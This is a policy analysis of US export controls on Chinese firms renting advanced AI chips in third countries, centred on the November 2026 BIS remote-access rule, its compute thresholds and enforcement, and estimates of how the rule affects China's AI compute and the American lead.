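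The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not comment, but its announcement two weeks later makes the industry's objection hard to defend.

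The House committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The department could require signal-based location checks, but it could also accept only "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026), who has no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this wording does not require surprise inspections, so a company could prepare for the audits. The dummy servers make that concern hard to dismiss. The requirement also applies when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred, so it would apparently miss the many chips already installed abroad unless they change hands.

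Even a perfect location-tracking system would show only where a chip is. A processor in Johor would report the same location whether a Malaysian bank or a Chinese AI developer was using it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published by Tech Policy Press, raises this objection among others. Better checks on shipments would also make renting chips abroad more attractive to Chinese companies that still want American ones.

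## Chinese companies renting chips abroad, and the US rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that rents chips abroad does not need to smuggle them into China. It signs a contract with a data-centre operator, for example in Johor, sends its data and programs over the network, and downloads the results. If it is training a model, it downloads a file of weights that it can then run anywhere, including on Huawei chips in China.

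The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let Chinese companies rent chips abroad for years, and they signed large contracts believing this was legal. In November 2026 BIS began to require licences for all but small rentals, and said that some earlier rentals had already been illegal.

### Why companies thought renting was lawful

American export law covers goods, software and technical information that cross a border or change hands, but not computing done for a customer. BIS used to advise that a provider of computing capacity was outside the regulations because it "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology" to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). That position is nearly twenty years old, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

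BIS came close to changing it with its October 2023 controls on Chinese-owned companies abroad, which covered chips sent anywhere "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. Read narrowly, those words cover only chips that the Chinese company receives, but read broadly, they also cover chips that a Malaysian company buys to serve a Chinese customer. BIS did not expressly mention renting, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts, and the industry relied on the narrow reading when it built its data centres.

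When BIS dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it warned that supplying chips to a data centre that trained models for Chinese companies could be a red flag for weapons or military-intelligence work, and that a foreign firm that did such training might be added to the Entity List, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*. An operator whose Chinese customer sold videos or insurance could reasonably conclude that the warning did not apply to it. A year later, BIS told genuine data-centre operators that they did not have to stop using their chips "until further notice", according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement*.

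BIS could also have written limits on renting into the licences it issued for chip exports, but it had not done so, according to Noah Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). Such limits would have made little difference in Malaysia, because buyers there needed no licence.

### What the known contracts bought

ByteDance's reported deal with Aolani Cloud for 36,000 B200s (82,000 H100e) is the largest whose size has been published. In December 2025 Tencent, the games and messaging company, agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s (34,000 H100e). INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, has used around 2,300 Blackwell chips (roughly 5,200 H100e if they are B200s) in an Indonesian data centre to train AI for finance and science.

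Tencent is paying $80,000 to use each chip, more than twice the $31,000 or so that a chip cost in the alleged Supermicro scheme. The two prices are not strictly comparable, because the rent also covers the building, electricity, staff and the provider's profit. Renting Blackwell chips was expensive, but a company as rich as Tencent could afford it, and its lawyers could have advised that it carried no risk of prosecution in the United States.

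The Diffusion Rule would have controlled the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so that number is a convenient benchmark for these clusters. If a B200 sustains 40 per cent of its peak speed in a long training run, ByteDance's 36,000 chips would finish 10^26 operations in about 36 days, Tencent's 15,000 in about 86 days, and INF Tech's 2,300 in about a year and a half. Tan describes INF Tech's chips as enough to adapt a frontier model but far too few to train a new one.

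Few details are known about other rentals. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in several Southeast Asian data centres, according to Tan. At least eleven state-linked Chinese organisations have sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Many of the customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years, so contracts signed in 2025 would run into the early 2030s.

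### How much they rent in total

The three contracts total about 121,000 H100e, and there is no public register of the rest. Cassia King's May 2026 estimate for everything Chinese companies rent ranges from 670,000 to 9 million H100e.

A calculation for Malaysia alone shows how the range can be this wide. About 1.4 gigawatts of data centres are running there, and a gigawatt of AI chips supplies roughly 1.2 million H100e. Estimates of the Chinese share of this capacity run from 30 per cent to about half, and nobody has published how much of that share is AI chips rather than the ordinary processors TikTok uses. Chinese companies would be renting about 126,000 H100e in Malaysia if they had 30 per cent of the capacity and a quarter of that were AI chips, or 840,000 if they had half and all of it were AI chips. Including capacity that customers have reserved but operators have not yet built would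 raise the figure several times over, since Malaysian developers have signed electricity agreements for six times as much power as the running sites use.

The top of King's range looks far too high for third countries. Applying Epoch AI's 18 per cent share to Stanford's world total gives about 3 million H100e for all countries outside the United States and China combined. Even if that stock had doubled since Stanford counted it, Chinese companies could not be renting 9 million there. They could reach that number only by renting a great deal inside the United States.

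A cruder method gives a figure of about 800,000 H100e, near the bottom of the range. ChinaTalk put all the compute available to Chinese companies, including rentals, at about 2.8 million H100e in April 2026, and Epoch AI's work on smuggling implies that about 2 million were physically in China at the end of 2025. Because both estimates are uncertain and were made by different methods, the difference between them could easily be wrong by half a million either way, but it fits what is known about Malaysia better than several million would. If it is about right, the three published contracts cover some 15 per cent of the market.

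### What BIS now requires

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued it, but its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

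The rule's central provision applies everywhere outside the United States. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre that gives, or will give, Chinese companies access to more than 12 million TPP. The same threshold applies to access by companies from Macau and from the other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.

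Once a data centre is over the limit, the seller needs a licence for every advanced chip it sends there, including chips meant for a local bank or university. An operator therefore risks its whole supply by keeping one large Chinese customer.

Operators cannot stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing in "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as sites that share resources and balance their workloads as one. A software connection is enough to link them. BIS also counts indirect access, so if a cloud company in Singapore rents a Malaysian cluster and lets a Chinese firm use it, BIS treats the cluster's operator as giving the Chinese firm access.

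BIS has interpreted the word "for" even more broadly. According to Holland & Knight, it covers a customer from a permitted country that trains a model on a Chinese company's behalf or supplies models to one. A Singaporean start-up that trained a model in Johor and sold it to a bank in Shanghai might be covered. Few operators know who buys their customers' products.

### Who has to check, and what happens if they cannot

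In American export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller cannot protect itself by not asking. The new rule requires the seller to collect the data centre's checks on its customers and be ready to give them to BIS. These checks must show whether anyone in China directly or indirectly owns or controls any customer. BIS included this requirement to stop companies from avoiding the rule through spin-offs and restructurings.

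If the data centre refuses to supply the information or does not have it, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the prohibited use. The seller must then resolve the doubt before shipping. It must also tell the buyer that a later change of use would need permission, according to another briefing in the National Law Review (2026). The presumption will probably cause more trouble than the licence requirement for a data centre landlord in Johor that has promised its tenants confidentiality and has never seen what runs on their servers.

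The licence requirement still applies after the chips are delivered. If a Thai operator buys 2,000 B200s for local customers and rents 500 of them to a Chinese company a year later, BIS treats the change of use as a new "transfer" within Thailand, and the operator needs a licence even if it had no part in the original import. American companies are not exempt. Microsoft can bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but it needs one to rent 500 B200s there to Tencent.

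The exemption for commercial recommender systems is narrow. It excludes any system that generates new content, and WilmerHale stresses that the software must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for recommendations. The provider or seller must also report the arrangement. ByteDance both trains chatbots and chooses videos for TikTok, and an AI chip can do either job. A provider that wants to use the exemption therefore needs some way to know what its customer is running, but cloud companies generally say they do not monitor this.

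### How low the limit is

National Law Review converted 12 million TPP into hardware. A data centre exceeds it with 758 of Nvidia's H100s or 334 B200s. Five of Nvidia's racks of 72 B200s are enough. The published contracts exceed it many times over:

| Renter | Chips | Total TPP | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 36,000 B200s | 1.3 billion | 108 |
| Tencent | 15,000 B200s | 540 million | 45 |
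| INF Tech | 2,300 Blackwells, counted as B200s | 83 million | 7 |

A cluster of 334 B200s draws about two-thirds of a megawatt. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts, which could hold about 5,000 B200s. The Diffusion Rule would have let a buyer in a middle-tier country import more than twice the new limit each year without a licence.

Concern about training does not explain a limit this low very well, because 334 B200s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, on the same assumption as before. But they could serve a finished model to many users, and the Bureau of Industry and Security refers to "training or running" advanced models. A low limit also makes it hard to split up a rental. To get ByteDance's 36,000 chips in lots of 333, a company would need more than a hundred unconnected data centres with no other Chinese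 customers, and it could not train one model efficiently across them.

Earlier the same month, Nvidia had passed on to data-centre operators its 49 per cent cap on its partners' Chinese business, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. That cap was much looser than the US rule, under which an operator at 49 per cent would need a licence with as few as 682 B200s in its data centre.

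### The rest of the rule

BIS requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia and the other four countries, whatever the chips will be used for. American-owned buyers there are exempt only if the supplier sends BIS a monthly report listing the parties and their parent companies, the final destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. These reports will give BIS a running record of what American companies install in these countries, and licence applications will do the same for local buyers. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries.

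The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to have a foreign factory make chips to its own design, as TSMC unknowingly did for Huawei. Factories must presume that the most advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips. BIS has removed two of the ways to rebut that presumption for designers from China and many other places, including the five new licence countries, so these designers generally need its approval. Holland & Knight points out that designers based in Israel also need approval, even though chips sold to Israel need no licence, and may face immediate disruption.

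Finally, BIS removed the rest of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights, but kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

### The deadline of 17 February

Data centres that were already supplying Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence. If they continue without one after 17 February 2027, they "face future export restrictions". BIS will judge applications case by case and has not published a standard for approval. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, which leaves BIS four weeks to make any changes before the February deadline.

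The licence requirement also covers the Japanese provider that serves Tencent, although Japan is one of America's closest allies and is not among the five countries. The provider can apply for a licence, cut Tencent's share to fewer than 334 chips, or keep the contract and give up buying more American chips. Aolani faces the same choice if it has installed ByteDance's cluster. Each has to decide before knowing how BIS will treat the others.

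WilmerHale found the legal basis of the deadline unclear, because BIS did not identify the prohibition that an existing provider would be breaking. BIS has always controlled shipments of chips to new owners, and when a provider starts renting to a Chinese company, BIS can at least point to a change of use. Continuing a contract signed in 2025 involves neither a new shipment nor a change of use. BIS can still deny the provider more chips, and the wording of the threat suggests that BIS has this penalty in mind.

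### Were the old contracts illegal?

In the rule's preamble, BIS now asserts that the 2023 requirement for chips sent "for an entity" always applied not only when the Chinese company received the chips, but also when it was the purchaser behind the transaction or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS writes that companies that broke the requirement "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure".

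On that reading, anyone who shipped chips to Malaysia after 2023 for a data centre that ByteDance was going to fill needed a licence. Nvidia's 49 per cent cap would have kept some partners compliant, but not reliably, because Nvidia applied it to a partner's whole business and BIS counts each data centre separately. A company with two equal sites could meet the cap while renting one of them almost entirely to Chinese customers.

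Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", which seems generous to BIS. The broad reading fits the wording, but it is hard to reconcile with advice that computing services were outside the regulations. BIS had also supported a bill in Congress to give it power over remote access, which implies it thought it lacked some of that power. Its 2026 promise that operators need not stop using their chips offers little protection, because it covered only operators that otherwise complied with the regulations.

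The claim may help BIS even if it never wins a case. Suppliers that shipped to the large sites with Chinese tenants now have a reason to disclose their records, since companies that voluntarily report a violation can usually expect more lenient treatment. BIS would learn a good deal from those records about who has been renting chips.

### Chips inside the United States

A Chinese company that loses its contract in Johor could try to rent chips in Virginia. According to National Law Review, the new rule does not apply there because a chip in an American data centre has not been exported, and a "transfer" under the regulations happens within a foreign country. BIS also cannot stop the sale of chips to a company operating in the United States, even a subsidiary of a foreign company, according to Tan.

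There is little public evidence of how much computing Chinese companies already rent in the United States. In January 2025 Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told ChinaTalk that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other cloud companies, but he did not separate the cloud companies' American data centres from their foreign ones. CNAS's *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (June 2026) warned that American cloud services could be supplying China with the computing it lacks, and called for government oversight of those services.

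Tan predicted that a rule covering only foreign data centres would push Chinese companies towards American ones. Moving work that runs on tens of thousands of chips will not be easy, because American providers are short of power and have plenty of other customers. Some companies will still manage to move, for example from Johor to Virginia, without losing any computing power.

### The Remote Access Security Act

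Congress could close the gap by passing the Remote Access Security Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would expand BIS's authority to cover foreign persons' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services. BIS could then require licenses for rentals of chips in Virginia as well as in Malaysia, without having to present a rental as a transfer of hardware. It could also seek civil and criminal penalties against providers.

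The House of Representatives passed an earlier version of the bill in 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. The House passed a revised version on 12 January 2026. Michael Lawler, the New York Republican who sponsored it, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in American export controls. Two Republicans, David McCormick and Tom Cotton, and two Democrats, Ron Wyden and Chris Coons, back the Senate version. The Senate has not passed the bill, which will lapse and have to be reintroduced if senators do not act before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

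Lawler told Congress that the existing controls on physical exports did not apply to remote access, according to the Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). He was arguing for the bill, but a data-centre operator challenging the November rule could quote him against BIS. Passing the bill would remove that weakness in BIS's legal position for future rentals, but would not make its account of the past more convincing.

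American cloud companies would bear most of the cost of the bill. They would have to verify their customers much as banks do, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* also notes. The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* warns that this kind of legislation would probably limit AI development in the United States as well as in rival countries. The extent would depend on BIS, because the bill gives it authority but leaves the details to later regulations. A requirement that covered only customers renting more than a few hundred chips would affect a small part of the market.

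### Was it wise to use the lever now?

In May 2026, Tan set out the arguments for and against controls. Supporters, including Feith, argue that renting a chip gives a developer the same computing power as buying one. Some military uses, such as autonomous weapons, need chips on site, but training models and analysing intelligence do not.

One objection to cutting off rentals now is that the United States would give up a threat it may need later. If it leaves renting alone, it could cut off access quickly if Chinese AI became much more dangerous, and Chinese companies that had come to rely on rented chips would have no time to adjust. Once it cuts them off, they start looking for substitutes and the threat loses its force. Tan therefore describes cloud controls as a lever that Washington can pull only once.

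This objection is weaker against the rule BIS actually wrote, because BIS can loosen or tighten a licence system from year to year. It might approve Tencent's contract for twelve months and then reconsider. Chinese companies will still respond to the uncertainty, and any factories China builds to replace rented chips will remain even if Washington later relaxes the rule. But Chinese companies have been trying to replace American chips since 2022, and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory will limit how much they can speed up.

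Supporters think controls give Washington more to bargain with. As long as Chinese companies could rent B200s in Malaysia, permission to import the weaker H200 was worth less to them, which may be one reason Beijing showed little enthusiasm for the offer. With rentals restricted, a licence to rent chips abroad or to import the H200 becomes more valuable. The February deadline falls a few weeks after the trade truce expires, so officials could offer approvals as part of a deal. That would suit the Treasury, which leads on trade with China, but disappoint anyone who wanted the rule for security reasons alone.

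Tan also expected China, which makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, to retaliate with rare earths, as it did in 2025. China had not retaliated against the new rule by early December.

Restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips could also deprive the United States of intelligence. American cloud companies can technically see a lot of what their customers do, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the government collect information from them about foreigners abroad. A Chinese developer that trains its models on Amazon's servers might therefore reveal its progress to American agencies. This argument has some force for American providers, especially in the United States. It has much less for a Malaysian data centre whose Chinese tenant brings its own servers, which is the kind of arrangement BIS's rule does most to discourage. The rule leaves out American data centres,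 so it preserves the source of intelligence that Tan thought worth considering, whether or not BIS intended this.

Providers in third countries have the strongest complaint. They have to investigate who owns their customers and convince their suppliers that they did so properly, which costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one. Tan warned that some might prefer Chinese chips that come with no such duties. Given Huawei's shortages, this is mainly a risk for later in the decade. In the nearer term, operators will turn away lawful Chinese customers because checking them costs more than their business is worth.

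Tan suggested starting with companies on the Entity List and examining only clusters large enough to train frontier models. A limit at that level would have spared most small providers while still covering ByteDance and Tencent. It would also have let Chinese companies run their trained models on thousands of rented chips in each of many data centres.

### Can BIS enforce it?

The monthly reports BIS receives from the five countries list the chips but not who rents them. To find out who is using the chips, BIS will have to request the customer records that sellers and data centres keep.

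A company that wants to hide can rent through shell companies with no visible Chinese owner, disguise its internet address, or spread its work over clusters in different countries, as Tan describes. The presumption of knowledge works well against a data centre that refuses to answer questions, but less well against one that answers with false documents. The Supermicro case suggests that some people in this business will go to a lot of trouble to mislead inspectors.

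Large clusters are harder to hide. A cluster of 36,000 B200s uses about 72 megawatts and costs billions of dollars. Few companies in the world could pay that, so a seller has good reason to ask who is behind an unknown firm that orders so many chips. Nvidia and a handful of server makers supply almost all the hardware, and they have more to lose than a small operator in Bangkok. BIS is therefore more likely to stop another company like Aolani than to find twenty Chinese start-ups renting 500 chips each.

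The threat of losing future supplies works best on operators that want to grow. An owner with a full data centre, a seven-year Chinese contract and no plans to expand could keep serving its tenant after February and would not need new chips until the old ones wear out. BIS has kept harsher options for such owners, including the Entity List and temporary export bans. If it is unwilling to use them against a company like the Japanese provider that serves Tencent, other owners with full data centres will have little reason to give up their Chinese tenants.

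## How much the hubs change the American lead in AI

If BIS enforces the November rule, Chinese developers will lose some of the chips they train models on. The effect on the American lead depends on how much of China's compute comes from abroad and how many months of progress that compute is worth. Researchers have estimated both, but the second is much harder to measure.

### Where China's compute comes from

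The Institute for Progress estimated in October 2026 that Chinese companies had access to about 4.6 million H100e, including about 1 million rented abroad, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The think tank expected the total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, including 2.8 million rented. It made this forecast before BIS restricted rentals.

American-designed chips would make up about 65 per cent of the 2027 total, or 5.7 million H100e. If all the rented chips are American designs, Chinese companies would have about 2.9 million H100e of American chips in China, bought or smuggled, and 3.1 million of Chinese chips. Rentals, American chips in China and Chinese chips would each supply about a third of the total. Rentals would grow fastest, providing 43 per cent of the increase compared with 22 per cent of the total now, so the rule matters more for China's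 growth than for what it already has.

ChinaTalk built its own model in November and also found that rentals supply about a fifth of China's compute. The rental share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100e, when the model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, the size ChinaTalk considers useful for training the most advanced models. Chinese companies rent chips in larger clusters than they usually build from domestic chips. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that writes about careers and AI risk, describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. At the usual eight chips each, those servers would have held about 2,400 chips, just above ChinaTalk's threshold.

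Estimates of the total vary much more than estimates of the rented part. In April, ChinaTalk put the total at 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and thought rentals were more than a third of it, or about 1 million. If the 1.2 million now rented is about a fifth, ChinaTalk's total has risen to around 6 million. Its second April estimate, based on demand, assumed that a fifth of all Chinese AI chips were working at any moment. Assuming a tenth would have given 5.6 million.

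China's total compute could be higher still. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, that is 1.8 million H100e, nearly three times the 660,000 that Epoch AI estimated for smuggling through 2025. If that figure is right, rentals are a smaller share of China's compute than in either model.

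ChinaTalk found that three sites in Johor hold about 94 per cent of the overseas compute that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants, and Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam has most of the rest. The Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100e between January and October 2026, so more than half of the rented compute may be less than a year old. Epoch AI's data leave out some rented compute, including the Japanese cluster that serves Tencent and one that ByteDance runs in Norway.

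### How a compute advantage becomes a lead in months

The leading American developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, the Institute for Progress used the historical relationship between compute and model ability to convert this gap into a lead of about 13 months.

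A simple formula can check that figure. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the one behind will reach the leader's present level after a fixed time:

lead in months = log₂(compute ratio) × months per doubling

A developer that is behind by a factor of 16 needs four doublings to reach the leader's current level. At Stanford's growth rate for world AI compute, 3.3 times a year, compute doubles about every seven months. Four doublings would therefore take 28 months, more than twice the think tank's estimate.

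The gap closes once better methods are counted. Egan estimates that these methods halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months. A developer whose chips double every seven months would therefore double its "effective" compute about every 3.7 months.

| Assumption | Months per doubling | Lead from a 16-fold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in chips only | 7.0 | 28 months |
| Growth in chips and better methods | 3.7 | 15 months |
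| Institute for Progress | 3.25 (implied) | 13 months |

The 13-month estimate therefore looks reasonable if Chinese developers learn the new methods as fast as American ones do. If they learn them later, the lead should be longer.

The ratio depends on whether it covers only the leading developers, as the 16-fold figure does, or each country as a whole. Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, says the United States as a whole has about seven times China's compute. At 3.25 months per doubling, a sevenfold advantage amounts to a lead of about nine months.

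### Why the measured gap is about half as long

Epoch AI finds that the best Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The UK's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV.

These comparisons probably understate the gap a little because they use release dates. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the gap to account for this. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap might grow to nine months. It cites an index on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's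 Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47. The index's tests had recently changed, though, and a difference in points does not convert directly into months.

The Institute for Progress attributes the missing 6.5 months to distillation. On the institute's scale, 6.5 months is two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

### What the rule might take away

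ChinaTalk estimates that, because of the November rule, Chinese developers will have a given amount of compute in large clusters six months later than they otherwise would. The estimate depends mostly on what share of the rented compute the rule stops, which depends on how many licences BIS grants and how many companies evade the rule. Each extra 10 percentage points stopped delays China by slightly more than a month by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay means stopping a little over half.

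This can be checked in the same way as the 13-month lead. A report by International Data Corporation and the Chinese server maker Inspur, cited in Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*, forecasts that China's AI compute will grow by 87.9 per cent in 2026. At that rate, a company that loses a quarter of its compute would need a little over five months to regain it.

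Rentals now make up a third of China's frontier-usable compute. If their share rises as fast as the Institute for Progress expected for the total, it will reach about 48 per cent by the end of 2027.

| Rented share of frontier-usable compute | Delay if the rule stops half of rentals | Delay if it stops all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 33 per cent | 3.5 months | 7.7 months |
| 48 per cent | 5.2 months | 12.4 months |

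The bottom row is close to ChinaTalk's result, so six months is plausible if BIS enforces the rule fairly well and the rental market would otherwise have kept growing. That figure would be too high for the first year.

A six-month delay in compute, however, delays models by less than six months. At China's growth rate, it leaves the country with about 27 per cent less compute. On the scale that converts a 16-fold compute advantage into a 13-month lead, this loss adds only about a month and a half to the American lead. An estimate using China's own growth in chips and Egan's figure for better methods gives a little over two months.

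The two answers differ because methods keep improving after a developer loses chips. A Chinese company with 27 per cent less compute in 2028 can still use what researchers have learned since 2026, so the loss delays its models less than it delays its growth in compute. ChinaTalk also warns that the gap in models is likely to be narrower than the gap in compute.

The effect could be larger than two months. Researchers need chips to find better methods, so a shortage slows that work too. Comparing chips by peak arithmetic speed also undervalues the ones China rents. Epoch AI's newer index estimates how many requests a chip can serve when a model does long tasks. By that measure, Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell chip, has eight times the capacity of the H200, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). In a test with one Chinese model, the GB300 delivered only about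 half of what the index predicted. Even so, Chinese companies can get Blackwell chips only by renting or smuggling them, and developers now use much of their compute for this kind of work, having models produce and check trial answers.

Compute also limits how many people can use a model. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, Heim compared AI chips with production lines. A company with few can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many. Heim predicted that Chinese models would match American ones in 2025. They did not by Epoch AI's measure, but the comparison still holds. A Chinese developer that loses access to computing in Johor might keep enough compute for its next big model and serve fewer customers.

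### What Chinese developers have said and done

Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, found signs of training on Blackwell chips in six leading models from four Chinese developers, according to ChinaTalk. If this is correct, foreign chips have helped to make several of China's best models. These signs cannot show how much the chips helped or whether the developers rented them or used smuggled ones.

Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi models, has been accused of training partly on restricted American chips in third countries, including Thailand. The Chinese embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded, according to *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026), a market commentary that does not set out the evidence. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than other Chinese developers on overseas data centres with Nvidia chips, according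 to Lin, in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*. Someone familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. That suggests Moonshot uses a good deal of overseas computing, but it does not show where the chips are. Most companies thought renting them was legal at the time.

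Tencent has been the most open about the rule's effects. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that the rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training schedule for Tencent's next models, as CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* reports. Executives usually prefer to reassure investors, so this is good evidence that the loss matters. In early November, before the rule came out, Oracle had also cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after American officials raised concerns. If those were B200s, they would have equalled about 230,000 H100e, almost a fifth of what ChinaTalk estimates Chinese companies rent in large clusters.

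The reported delays are harder to interpret. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November, but Reuters reported on 26 November that it was late. One source said the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule had been in force for only a week, and existing providers have until February to get a licence. A model due in November should have been nearly finished when the rule took effect, so something else probably caused at least part of the delay. In September, Anthropic said it had disrupted efforts to distil its models and attributed some of those efforts to Zhipu and Moonshot.

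The rule is having some effect on the rental market before its deadline. Nanos and colleagues report that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and Tom's Hardware cites a Bloomberg report of spare capacity in the region. Operators could become bolder, though, if BIS grants licences generously.

The exemption for recommendation systems could also weaken it. DayOne runs the two largest Johor sites, and 69 per cent of its revenue comes from a technology company with a leading short-video platform. ChinaTalk takes this company to be ByteDance. If BIS accepts a loose account of what the company does with its AI chips, Chinese companies could keep much of the compute in Johor.

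### Distillation may matter more than rented chips

Distillation saves compute because a developer can copy abilities that another developer used a lot of compute to create. American companies now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques, in which a model tries many answers and learns from the successful ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A Chinese developer can collect the successful answers and train on them directly.

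Anthropic said that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. CNAS (2026) points out that when one Chinese developer gains this way, others can gain too by distilling from its model.

On the scale used above, losing every rented chip in a large cluster today would set China back about two months in model quality. The Institute for Progress estimates that losing distillation would set it back six and a half months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly estimates that the American lead could almost double without distillation.

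The evidence behind these estimates is thin. The Institute for Progress relied partly on DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model. In one, training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent. This shows that a weak model can learn quickly from a strong one, but it is much less informative about how far distillation can bring an already strong model towards the frontier.

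ChinaTalk thinks the think tank's figure is too low for a different reason. Chinese developers benefit from following a few months behind, because they can read about techniques that have already worked and buy specialised training data after its price has fallen. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-structure model, within seven months of its release, but still doubts that such spillovers are enough for developers with little compute to keep up.

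Although ByteDance is among the biggest Chinese renters of foreign chips, its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff in July that the company would not use distillation to improve its models and acknowledged that this was causing it to fall behind. One company's experience cannot prove much, but it suggests that renting a lot of compute does not make up for giving up distillation.

American companies have started to make distillation harder by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence shows a fall of 90 to 99 per cent in the data that distillers collect, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round these measures. According to ChinaTalk, a model writing software has to send its actions to the customer's computer,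 where a distiller can record them and test whether the code works. Resellers in China also provide access to Claude through foreign intermediaries.

If the measures last, Chinese developers will have to do more reinforcement learning themselves, which requires chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the limits on distillation to affect updates to existing models first, and the loss of rented compute to seriously affect the large training runs behind new flagship models. Chinese companies would then feel both effects at about the same time.

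### H200 sales and Chinese chips

American chip sales to China could offset the effect of the rental rule. By May 2026, American officials had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. If most were H200s, they would have supplied close to 900,000 H100e, almost as much as the companies rent. Few of the chips arrived. Beijing told companies to hold off buying H200s to protect its own chipmakers, and in July American officials called the number of Nvidia processors shipped "trivial", according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. Nvidia now says it has stopped shipping them.

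In their place, Chinese companies bought more than a million of Nvidia's gaming and design graphics cards in 2026 to use for AI, according to 80,000 Hours. These cards fall just under the limits in the export rules.

ByteDance and Alibaba also applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Measured in H100e, those chips would have provided about as much compute as China's entire rented supply. BIS returned the applications without acting on them. Had it approved them, the chips would have replaced almost all the compute the November rule could take away. Because Huawei cannot meet demand in China, the Institute for Progress expects American sales to add to China's compute without displacing Chinese chips.

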